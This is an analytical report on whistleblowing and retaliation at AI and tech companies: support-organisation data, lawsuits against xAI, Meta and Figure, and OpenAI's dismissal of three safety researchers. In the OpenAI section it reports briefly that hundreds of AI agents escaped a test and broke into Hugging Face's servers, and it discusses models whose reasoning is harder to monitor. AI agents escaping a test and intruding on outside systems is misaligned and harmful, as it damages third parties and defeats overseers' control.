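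Double counting is harder to avoid, since the organisations routinely refer people to one another. Haugen was a client of Whistleblower Aid and appears in AIWI's library. Baig is a client of Psst and appears in the court records. If The Signals Network, Psst and Whistleblower Aid each reported ten AI clients, the true total could be from 10 to 30. The Government Accountability Project asks applicants where else they have sought help, which would catch some duplicates, but another group could hardly confirm the overlap without revealing that the person was its client.

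One solution would be to give each client a random code to share with every organisation she contacts, so that researchers could compare codes instead of names. Software might also help. ASML's *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst* describes tools that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built for Psst. One of them splits each encrypted report into fragments on separate servers, which release them only when enough reports name the same company and type of issue. It is designed to connect different people with the same concern rather than to find duplicate records of one person, but it shows that computers can match confidential records without anyone reading them first. In August 2025 Psst's staff still matched reports themselves, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

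The lab also built a way to confirm that an anonymous person works at a particular company. The person sends an email from their work account containing a code disguised as a grocery list, and the software checks the message's digital signature. With a similar tool, a support organisation could verify and report how many of its clients came from frontier AI companies.

Published totals would need a minimum group size, as survey results do. With a minimum of ten, The Signals Network could not publish its technology total of about nine, let alone break it down by company or type of retaliation. Pooling several organisations' clients would produce larger groups, but frequent updates could still expose individuals. If a pooled total for one company rose from 12 to 13 in a month when that company had dismissed a single researcher, her former managers might guess that she had gone for help. Annual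 figures would make that guess much harder.

### Campaigners and donors

Many of these organisations want the law to change. The Signals Network supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. The National Whistleblower Center's *Reviewing NWC's Impact in 2025* says the group helped Senator Grassley draft the bill. David Colapinto, a co-founder of the Center, is also a founding partner of the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which could gain clients from stronger whistleblower laws. The Center forbids its referral programme from sending whistleblowers to lawyers who are its own employees, directors or contractors. AIWI presses companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and also gathers evidence about how those companies behave.

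Support organisations also need donors, and rising requests help to persuade donors to give. The Signals Network's post about its 220 requests ends with an appeal for donations. One of the seven funders it thanks by name in its impact report is the Future of Life Institute, which also grades AI companies on their whistleblowing policies. The report doesn't include the amount the Institute gave. The Institute's scores and The Signals Network's case figures are therefore not entirely independent, although nothing suggests the Institute influenced the figures.

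Support organisations have reasons to emphasise both the dangers and the benefits of speaking up. Donors and legislators are more likely to act if it looks dangerous, but employees deciding whether to come forward need some reason to think it is worthwhile. AIWI published its library partly for such employees and asks readers to share it with them, which may be why the findings stress impact and good outcomes. Companies have an interest in making retaliation look rare.

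An outside researcher with access to the files could check the numbers without exposing the clients. Protect did something close to this under its former name, Public Concern at Work, when it worked with the University of Greenwich on *Whistleblowing*, a study of 1,000 people who had called its advice line. A similar study of AI workers would probably need the combined files of several organisations over several years to cover even a hundred people.

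## What lawsuits by AI and tech employees show

Support organisations keep their evidence private, but a lawsuit puts one worker's account on the public record. In the complaint, the document that opens a case, the worker gives dates, names the managers responsible and identifies the laws she thinks they broke. If the case continues, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its witnesses under oath. Lawsuits about other matters can also produce evidence. For example, Todor Markov made his declaration about OpenAI's exit agreements in Elon Musk's suit against the company, which a jury rejected in May 2026.

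Most of what the public knows from retaliation suits, though, comes from complaints, which give only one side's account. Kim's lawyers signed his complaint against xAI, but he didn't swear to it. California law also generally protects statements in court papers from defamation claims, so a worker can accuse a named manager in a complaint with less legal risk than in a newspaper.

### What a worker has to prove

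A retaliation suit in the United States has the same four elements as a complaint to OSHA: a protected report, the employer's knowledge of it, harm, and a link between the report and the harm. Many cases fail because the law did not protect the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of certain kinds of fraud and of violations of SEC rules. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is broader. It protects a worker who had reasonable cause to believe, even if mistakenly, that she was disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation.

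Harm is easy to show when the company has fired someone, so the two sides usually argue about whether the worker's report led to the firing. The worker points to a short gap between the report and the dismissal, good reviews beforehand, or a manager who kept changing his explanation. The employer looks for criticism of her work that predates the report. Both laws divide the burden of proof as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would, so she has to show only that her report contributed to the decision.

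Before any of that, the employer can ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage, the judge assumes that the worker's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, it continues, but the judge has not found that anyone retaliated.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim's case is about AI safety in the narrow sense. He joined xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Zheng, Melzer and MacMullin, 2026), his lawyers allege the following events.

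In December 2024 xAI promoted Kim, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of its co-founders. That month he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few people and resources. In January he warned that Grok could help users build bombs or biological weapons. Ba responded to warnings from Kim, Hendrycks and others by saying that "AI safety is useless".

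In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and Kim told Ba that the model was biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. Kim moved to the safety team full-time that month. In August he sent xAI's legal department a written report on discrimination, which Ba also received.

On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Musk, who told him that Ba had been unable to name any rubric (a set of scoring criteria) that xAI used to evaluate its models. On Monday evening, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim had expected to demonstrate his findings to company leaders that week.

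The three-day gap is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim had complained to Ba for nine months without losing his job, and xAI had let him move into safety work. His lawyers don't allege that Ba knew about Friday's briefing. A jury could conclude that Ba fired Kim for going over his head about safety, or that Ba fired him because the two had fallen out for other reasons.

The evidence of pretext has a similar weakness. The lawyers write that Ba made and withdrew a series of false accusations at the final meeting, but their detailed account of it gives only one reason, the failing project. The shifting explanations come from a later argument between Ba and Hendrycks, which Hendrycks described to Kim by phone that night. The lawyers don't say what those explanations were.

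Hendrycks would therefore be an important witness. He also joined the final meeting by phone and objected that Ba had no grounds to dismiss Kim. But he isn't a neutral witness. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Kim also claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. A company can have two motives at once, and lawyers often plead several in case one fails. If a jury found that xAI fired Kim only to stop the vesting, the firing would have been unfair but not retaliation for raising a concern.

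#### Turning a safety concern into a legal claim

Kim worried that Grok was dangerous, and his lawyers had to connect that worry to specific laws. They cite a federal criminal law against giving information about making weapons to someone who intends violence, a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" by AI systems, and consumer protection law. xAI could answer that it knew of no such user and that the California provision is a statement of policy, not a rule a company can break. Kim would reply that he needed only a reasonable belief.

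The complaint's clearest allegation of illegal conduct may not help Kim. His lawyers allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid safety tests that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. They don't say that Kim reported this, and section 1102.5 doesn't cover violations of European law. California's SB 53 might have protected him, but it didn't take effect until January 2026.

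Kim also sued under section 98.6 of the Labor Code. Under that section, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to rebut the presumption. Kim's August report and September briefing both fall within that period, so the main dispute may be whether the law protected them.

He sued on 9 June 2026, three days before the planned stock market listing of SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Neither company immediately commented. He may have chosen the date for leverage, although that wouldn't make the allegations false. News coverage had reported no ruling by August. Ba had by then left xAI to return to the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, so he may eventually give his version as a former employee.

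### Attaullah Baig and Meta

Baig's case concerns data security at WhatsApp rather than AI safety. It is useful because judges have examined it several times and Meta has given its side.

Baig joined WhatsApp in 2021. He alleges that a security exercise showed about 1,500 engineers could copy users' personal data without leaving a trace, which he believed broke a privacy order the Federal Trade Commission had imposed on the company in 2020. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025) reports that he repeatedly raised this with his managers and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024. That November he sent a tip to the SEC. He says he told Zuckerberg about the tip in December, and Meta told him in February 2025 that it would include him in a round of layoffs for poor performance.

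Meta replies that Baig was a poor performer, and told SecurityWeek that several senior engineers had independently judged his work to be below the company's expectations. Meta also disputes his description of himself as WhatsApp's head of security, saying he was a software engineering manager with several directors above him. Baig's lawyer at Psst then sent reporters emails in which Meta employees called him head of security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). Both descriptions may be accurate, since someone can hold the role informally without the title.

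Baig's performance is in dispute. He says that his supervisor praised his "extreme focus and clarity", then first criticised his work three months later, three days after he first disclosed his concerns. He also says that later reviews cited his security complaints as a reason for marking him down. On his account, the bad reviews were themselves retaliation.

OSHA, to which Baig complained before he sued, disagreed. In a letter that Meta gave to CyberScoop, the agency wrote that it saw no reasonable expectation of a link, largely because the company had repeatedly raised concerns about Baig's performance or behaviour. OSHA found those concerns in documents that Baig had supplied. But Baig had been issuing warnings for years, and most of the bad reviews fell between warnings, so timing alone can't show whether the reviews explain the dismissal or were part of the punishment.

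OSHA also doubted that his reports qualified for protection. The Department of Labor had made no final decision within the time limit, so Baig took his claim to federal court in September 2025. The court has since considered the elements of his claim one at a time:

- **March 2026.** Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case but left him free to try again. As Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains, he hadn't adequately alleged that he reported breaches of SEC disclosure rules, or the elements of securities or wire fraud.
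- **September 2026.** On a revised complaint, the court found it plausible that the law protected some of his reports, and let part of the case continue, according to Berg (2026), in *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*.
- **October 2026.** Meta moved to the next element. It argued that Baig still hadn't shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.
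- **27 November 2026.** The judge ruled that Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew or suspected. Meta and three executives must now face the claim, according to Eslinger's *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (2026).

Baig needed four versions of his complaint to get this far, and nobody has yet decided why Meta dismissed him. His first concern was a risk he had discovered to WhatsApp's users, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected him only insofar as he had reported that Meta was misleading its investors about that risk. An engineer who warned only about the users, and never mentioned shareholders or the SEC, might have lost permanently in March.

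### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes AI-powered humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in November 2025. He alleges that he warned executives, including the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and gashed a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that it fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct written complaints.

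Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that it was changing business direction. If the company's records confirm that it gave him one reason and the press another, his lawyers will have better evidence of pretext than Kim's have described so far. The discrepancy wouldn't prove retaliation, because a company could use a vague phrase to spare an employee's feelings.

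Gruendel's claim about investors may matter legally as much as his claim about skulls. There may be no specific law against a start-up building a strong robot, but misleading its investors can be fraud. Like Baig, Gruendel is more likely to be protected if his safety concern was also about investors' money.

### Lukasz Krupski and Tesla

Krupski is the only one of these four known to have won a legal case, rather than the right to continue one. He worked as a service technician for Tesla in Norway and reported poor workplace safety and problems with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Only the Autopilot concern was about AI. He went first to his managers and later to regulators and the press, including the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which published stories in 2023 based on a large set of Tesla's internal files. Tesla said a disgruntled former employee had misused his access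 to take company data.

AIWI dates the dispute from 2021 and describes the litigation as "still ongoing". Its summary doesn't include what the courts held, so the employee's two wins aren't necessarily findings of retaliation. A court might, for example, rule for a worker because his employer broke dismissal rules, without deciding whether his reports led to the dismissal.

Norwegian law may have helped Krupski. Under the Working Environment Act, once a worker supplies information that gives reason to believe retaliation took place, the employer has to show that it didn't. Most US statutes would have required him to make a stronger initial case, although California's 90-day presumption comes close to the Norwegian rule.

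### Why few disputes reach a judgment

Judges end many retaliation cases before they hear any witnesses. The Department of Labor publishes the decisions of its administrative law judges, who can hear a Sarbanes-Oxley case after OSHA has investigated it. In seven consecutively numbered cases from 2014, the judges dismissed five, approved a settlement in one and ruled for the employer without a hearing in the other. None of the seven ended with a judge weighing testimony about the employer's reasons. The sample is tiny, old and from other industries, and a dismissal sometimes means that the worker has settled or moved to federal court.

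Arbitration agreements keep other disputes out of court, and challenging an agreement can take years. In June 2022, SpaceX fired four engineers the day after they circulated a letter criticising Musk's sexual posts on Twitter, and it fired four more within weeks. The eight sued in June 2024. SpaceX wanted a private arbitrator to hear the case, but a federal appeals court refused by two votes to one on 10 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. More than four years after the firings, no court has tested the engineers' allegations.

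Fired SpaceX engineers kept their case out of arbitration because a 2022 law lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration agreements. The engineers didn't have to make a strong allegation of harassment to qualify, as Varona (2026) notes in *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The dissenting judge objected that a worker could now escape arbitration by saying "the magic words". Congress has made no such exception for AI safety, so a researcher fired over a dangerous model would probably have to arbitrate if she had signed the usual agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former policy director, sued Meta in June 2026 on different grounds, arguing that its use of an arbitrator to silence her violated her right to free speech, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*.

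Settlement can end a case that seems to be going well for the worker. Satrajit Chatterjee, a former Google AI researcher, sued in the same county court as Kim and under the same section of the Labor Code. He had disputed a Google paper about using AI to design computer chips, so his concern was research integrity rather than safety. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) carries slightly more weight than Kim's because verifying a complaint means swearing that it is true. His case matches the Google dispute that AIWI describes as ending in a settlement. If they are the same, a court will probably never rule on his allegations.

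Cost affects who sues. Lawyers for workers often take a share of the award instead of an hourly fee, so they prefer clients who have lost a lot of money. Kim lost shares in a company whose new owner was about to hold the largest stock market listing in history. An AI tutor, who reviews Grok's answers to help train it, would have far less to sue for, even if she were fired for the same complaint. Baig has lawyers from both a non-profit and a private firm. Krupski won twice but received little money for years of litigation.

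A complaint also names the person suing, and any future employer can find it. When Kim sued, he already had a new job at an organisation where his dispute with xAI was unlikely to count against him. A researcher who still hoped to work at another frontier company would have more to lose, and might prefer an agreed departure and a neutral reference to a verdict in four years' time.

Visa rules also make suing harder for some foreign workers. Someone on an H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers that depends on a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Searching for a sponsor leaves little time to look for a lawyer, and suing from abroad is possible but harder. AI companies recruit heavily from overseas, so this could keep many people from suing, but complaints can't show how many, because those people never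 file one.

### Why a list of complaints is not a rate

A complaint is good evidence of when a worker says she raised each concern and with whom. The employer often accepts part of the account. Meta, for example, doesn't deny that it dismissed Baig, but it denies that his warnings were the reason. A detailed complaint can also be checked against documents later, which makes it more useful than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper. Until a court rules on the motive for a dismissal, both the worker's allegation and an employer's claim of poor performance are untested.

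Counting complaints introduces new problems. The SpaceX engineers are eight people in one lawsuit, so they could count as one case or eight. A researcher would have listed Baig's case as dismissed in April 2026 but as proceeding in December. Chatterjee, Baig and the SpaceX engineers would all appear on a list of tech lawsuits, but none of them reported a danger from AI.

Lawsuit counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. OpenAI's job applicants agree to arbitration, so a fired OpenAI employee may be unable to bring a public case like Kim's. If OpenAI faces fewer lawsuits than xAI, the difference could reflect the companies' contracts rather than how they treat people.

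Most importantly, legal complaints leave out most of the employees who raised concerns, so they can't be used to calculate a retaliation rate. Kim's lawyers mention that Hendrycks and unnamed others also pressed Ba about safety, and that most of the safety team left xAI after Kim's dismissal. They don't say how many others there were, whether any of them suffered for it, or why the team left. If five people had raised concerns, the retaliation rate would be 20% if xAI had punished only Kim and 100% if it had pushed out all five, but the public record would contain one lawsuit in both cases.

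## Disputed dismissals and public warnings without a court case

Some of the best-known disputes between AI companies and their staff have never reached a court, so nobody has had to testify under oath or hand over documents. Outsiders know about them from posts by the people who lost their jobs, company statements, and news stories that rely partly on unnamed sources. The best documented of these disputes began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

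### The three researchers and the leak inquiry

Many recent AI models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A model's monitorability is how well this works. Before joining OpenAI, the three contributed to an influential paper, with Korbak and Balesni as lead authors, that urged companies to preserve monitorability.

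Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they published a week after the firings. Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's newer models, called Astra, were harder to monitor. Balesni had tested models for behaviour their developers didn't intend. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined "pacing", a term for slowing AI development that AI company staff adopted in a letter that July.

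The same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, investigate the incident, and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Balesni was also in touch with Greenblatt, because each had drafted a proposal that companies not build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his draft before sharing it.

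*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, written by Wall Street Journal reporters and published in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

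Investigators saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any other reporter. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

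### The reasons each researcher heard

Each of the three has described a different explanation:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. According to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking trade secrets, which he denies.
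- **Wang** says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

Wang's explanation does not involve outside organisations. An inquiry into one leak might have uncovered three unrelated breaches, as can happen when investigators search people's phones and accounts. Or OpenAI might have wanted to dismiss all three employees and found a separate ground for each.

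In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers denied being The Information's source. They also wrote that colleagues had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation nobody had put to them. They urged OpenAI to preserve monitorability, set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, but didn't ask for their jobs back.

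OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express reproduced. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the whole industry should commit to monitorability, but declined to go into detail because they generally keep employment matters private.

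OpenAI has since said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not in itself a problem. If so, either Wang misunderstood why she lost her job or OpenAI gave her an incomplete explanation.

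### Weighing the two accounts

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni communicated with Greenblatt, partly on Signal, and that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. They disagree about whether any of this, or anything else, broke a rule, and about why OpenAI fired them.

OpenAI describes its policies as clear. The researchers wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they stood. Their wording does not rule out that he broke a rule unintentionally. OpenAI's case is much stronger if it wrote the rule down and showed it to him beforehand than if it settled on the rule afterwards.

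Several facts favour OpenAI. The inquiry began with a leak to the press, not with a complaint by any of the three. A rule against discussing model designs with outsiders is also not necessarily meant to silence critics, since Anthropic has one too. When Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October, it told its employees not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry about spies. Around the same period, according to Free Press Journal, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms.

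OpenAI had also not stopped the researchers from criticising it in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects some of their earlier remarks. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%.

The strongest evidence for the researchers is that OpenAI apparently hasn't told them what they did. Privacy and trade secrecy may explain why OpenAI won't tell the public, but they don't prevent it from writing to three people who already know the secrets. Balesni has invited OpenAI to do so. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it gave them the details of the further breach.

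The identities of the people fired are also some evidence of retaliation. OpenAI fired three of its most prominent advocates of monitorability and outside scrutiny on the same day, while it was negotiating how much outsiders could see. Korbak believes the company fired him because he had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. But the staff who argued most for working with outsiders were also the most likely to have shared information with them, so an honest leak inquiry might have identified the same three people.

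Balesni raised a third possibility after the Wall Street Journal published its reconstruction, writing that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case, the researchers would be innocent of misconduct, but OpenAI would not have retaliated against them. An outsider who proved that the three never leaked anything would still have to show why the company thought they had.

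### Legal protection and later events

Even if the researchers could prove their account, they might not have a legal claim. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He explained that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise the matter inside their company.

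The three also raised concerns internally, though. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak objected that METR wouldn't get enough access. They may be among the few people California's SB 53 covers, but they would still have to show that they had made a protected report and that it contributed to their dismissal.

No lawsuit by any of the three seems to have become public by early December 2026. They may have decided not to sue, or they may be in arbitration, which OpenAI's standard agreement requires for most disputes. They don't appear to be under a gagging order, since all three were still criticising the company in November.

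Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply appears to be public. Members of a minority party can't force a company to answer, but once Democrats take control of the House in January, a committee could issue a subpoena.

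The lawmakers also mentioned two other OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports no punishment of either employee. An estimate of OpenAI's retaliation rate should count both among the employees who raised concerns, but the public learned of them only because a newspaper had investigated the breach.

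On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The fired researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it didn't. However, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that all three researchers say the agreements fall short of Altman's public promise in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. METR's first assessment covers a single training run and is narrower than METR had proposed. These limits fit the researchers' theory that OpenAI wanted less scrutiny, but a company worried about leaks would have imposed similar ones.

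The same month, California sued OpenAI over the conduct of its agents. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, accused the company of a culture that puts growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His public accusations concern the agents rather than the firings, but if the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal emails about how executives treated safety staff, and some might become public.

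### The claimed effect on colleagues

The researchers also say their dismissal has frightened the people who still work at OpenAI. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang feared that employees wouldn't dare tell the new auditors what was going on. OpenAI's research leaders replied that spirited and often highly critical debates about safety happen there every day.

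Korbak's evidence is second-hand and comes from the people most likely to contact a fired colleague. Anyone who thought OpenAI had acted fairly would have less reason to write to him. Mowshowitz observed that no OpenAI employee had commented publicly on the dispute. Employees may have stayed silent out of fear, or because they knew more about the investigation than they were free to discuss.

Former staff have been more outspoken. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the firings would deter any employee from dissenting. She and other former employees know the company well, but they have no more access to the file than other outsiders.

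The firings could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers. An employee who doesn't know what the researchers did can't be sure of avoiding it. Suppose an engineer finds that a monitoring tool misses certain kinds of deception and wants METR's opinion. She could ask her manager for permission and wait, or she could decide it is safest to say nothing. Clear written rules about contact with outsiders, which the researchers asked for, would help her whatever the truth about their dismissal.

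The new assessors might hear about such fears but be unable to publish them. Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not necessarily that it was about employees' fears.

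A better test would compare the number of safety concerns OpenAI employees raised in the six months before October with the number in the six months after. OpenAI may have those figures, but it doesn't publish them. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because employees might have started taking their concerns to the assessors instead.

### Earlier dismissals with the same shape

#### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

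OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, which amounts to a denial.

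Unlike Korbak, Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI told him exactly which act it fired him for. He could therefore contest the reason in public. Mowshowitz thinks that the explanation made OpenAI look worse, and suggests that this experience may have influenced how the company handled the three researchers. That is a guess, but employers generally have an incentive to be vague, because a precise reason is easier to disprove.

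#### The safety executive, January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed "adult mode", a feature for sexual content. OpenAI says it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will draw their own conclusions.

OpenAI has a better reason for silence here than in the leak cases, because its accusation involves another employee. He may have asked for privacy, and he would have his own grounds for complaint if the company ignored him. The date of his first complaint would be useful evidence. If he complained before she objected to the feature, retaliation is less likely, though the company could still have punished her more harshly than it would have punished someone who had not objected.

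#### Timnit Gebru, 2020

Google and Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, disagree about whether it fired her. In late 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its employees. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google refused them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper hadn't met the company's bar for publication.

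AIWI lists the case under suppression of knowledge about AI risks. Some of the emails became public within days, so outsiders have more evidence than in the OpenAI disputes. But they can't see how strictly Google's reviewers treated papers that were less awkward for the company.

### Why concerns and rule-breaking coincide

All six people raised a concern shortly before the company accused them of breaking a rule or, in Gebru's case, said she had left by choice. In each case, the company holds most of the records that could be used to check its explanation.

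| Person | Concern | What the company says | Record that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Risks of large language models | She resigned, and her paper was below standard | Reviews of comparable papers |
| Aschenbrenner | Security at OpenAI | He leaked information | The document he shared |
| Safety executive | Adult mode and child safety | She discriminated against a colleague | The date of the colleague's complaint |
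| Korbak | Falling monitorability and METR's limited access | He mishandled sensitive information | His messages to METR and Greenblatt |
| Balesni | Designs that hide a model's reasoning | He mishandled sensitive information | The internal and shared versions of his proposal |
| Wang | The speed of AI development | She mishandled sensitive information | Her requests to remove the email access |

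Raising a concern can itself involve breaking company rules. People who want to persuade others of a danger often gather documents, contact executives outside their reporting line or ask an outside expert to check their reasoning, and companies restrict many of these activities for ordinary reasons. Korbak and Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt may have been both how they pursued a concern and the breach that led to their dismissal.

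There may therefore be no simple answer to whether OpenAI fired them for the concern or for the breach. The legal test is whether the employer would have done the same without the protected report. This is easier to apply, but it still requires evidence from inside the company.

### Evidence that could settle the disputes

Dated records would help most in judging these disputes. If OpenAI's managers had discussed removing Korbak before The Information published its story, the leak inquiry would look like a pretext. If his name first came up when investigators examined his contact with Greenblatt, the company's account would be more believable. An IT request from Wang dated nearly a year before her dismissal would support part of her story, and the access log would show how often she opened the executive's messages.

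Because the Signal messages disappeared, neither side can use them to show whether Korbak and Balesni kept OpenAI's secrets. Korbak also talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company should still have those records. The two versions of Balesni's proposal should also survive, and a reader with technical knowledge could compare them in an afternoon.

How OpenAI treated comparable staff would show whether it applied its rules evenly. Korbak says that disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so other employees probably used them too. Suppose investigators had found that eight employees had discussed work with outsiders on Signal, and that OpenAI had fired only the three who had objected to its new model designs. There are 56 ways to choose three people from eight, so if the objections had played no part, the chance of picking exactly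 those three would be 1 in 56, or just under 2%.

Such a result would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the three critics might also have shared the most sensitive material. The comparison would have to cover what people disclosed as well as which app they used. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and it could support that claim with anonymised examples of employees who broke the same rules and kept their jobs.

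An independent review could examine all this without publishing secrets. The reviewer would need the investigation file, the power to question managers, and interviews with Greenblatt and METR, who are outside OpenAI's control. The oversight bodies that received the researchers' letter could press for such a review. Board members would need to stay out of it, since Balesni says he discussed his work with at least one of them.

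OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a review. Its four new assessors won't carry one out, because their agreements cover models and safeguards, not personnel decisions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

### People who spoke out without losing their jobs

Shane Jones, who complained about Microsoft's AI image generator, is the only whistleblower in AIWI's case library who still works for the company he criticised. He raised the problem internally before taking it to regulators and the public in 2024, and AIWI still listed him as a Microsoft employee in March 2026.

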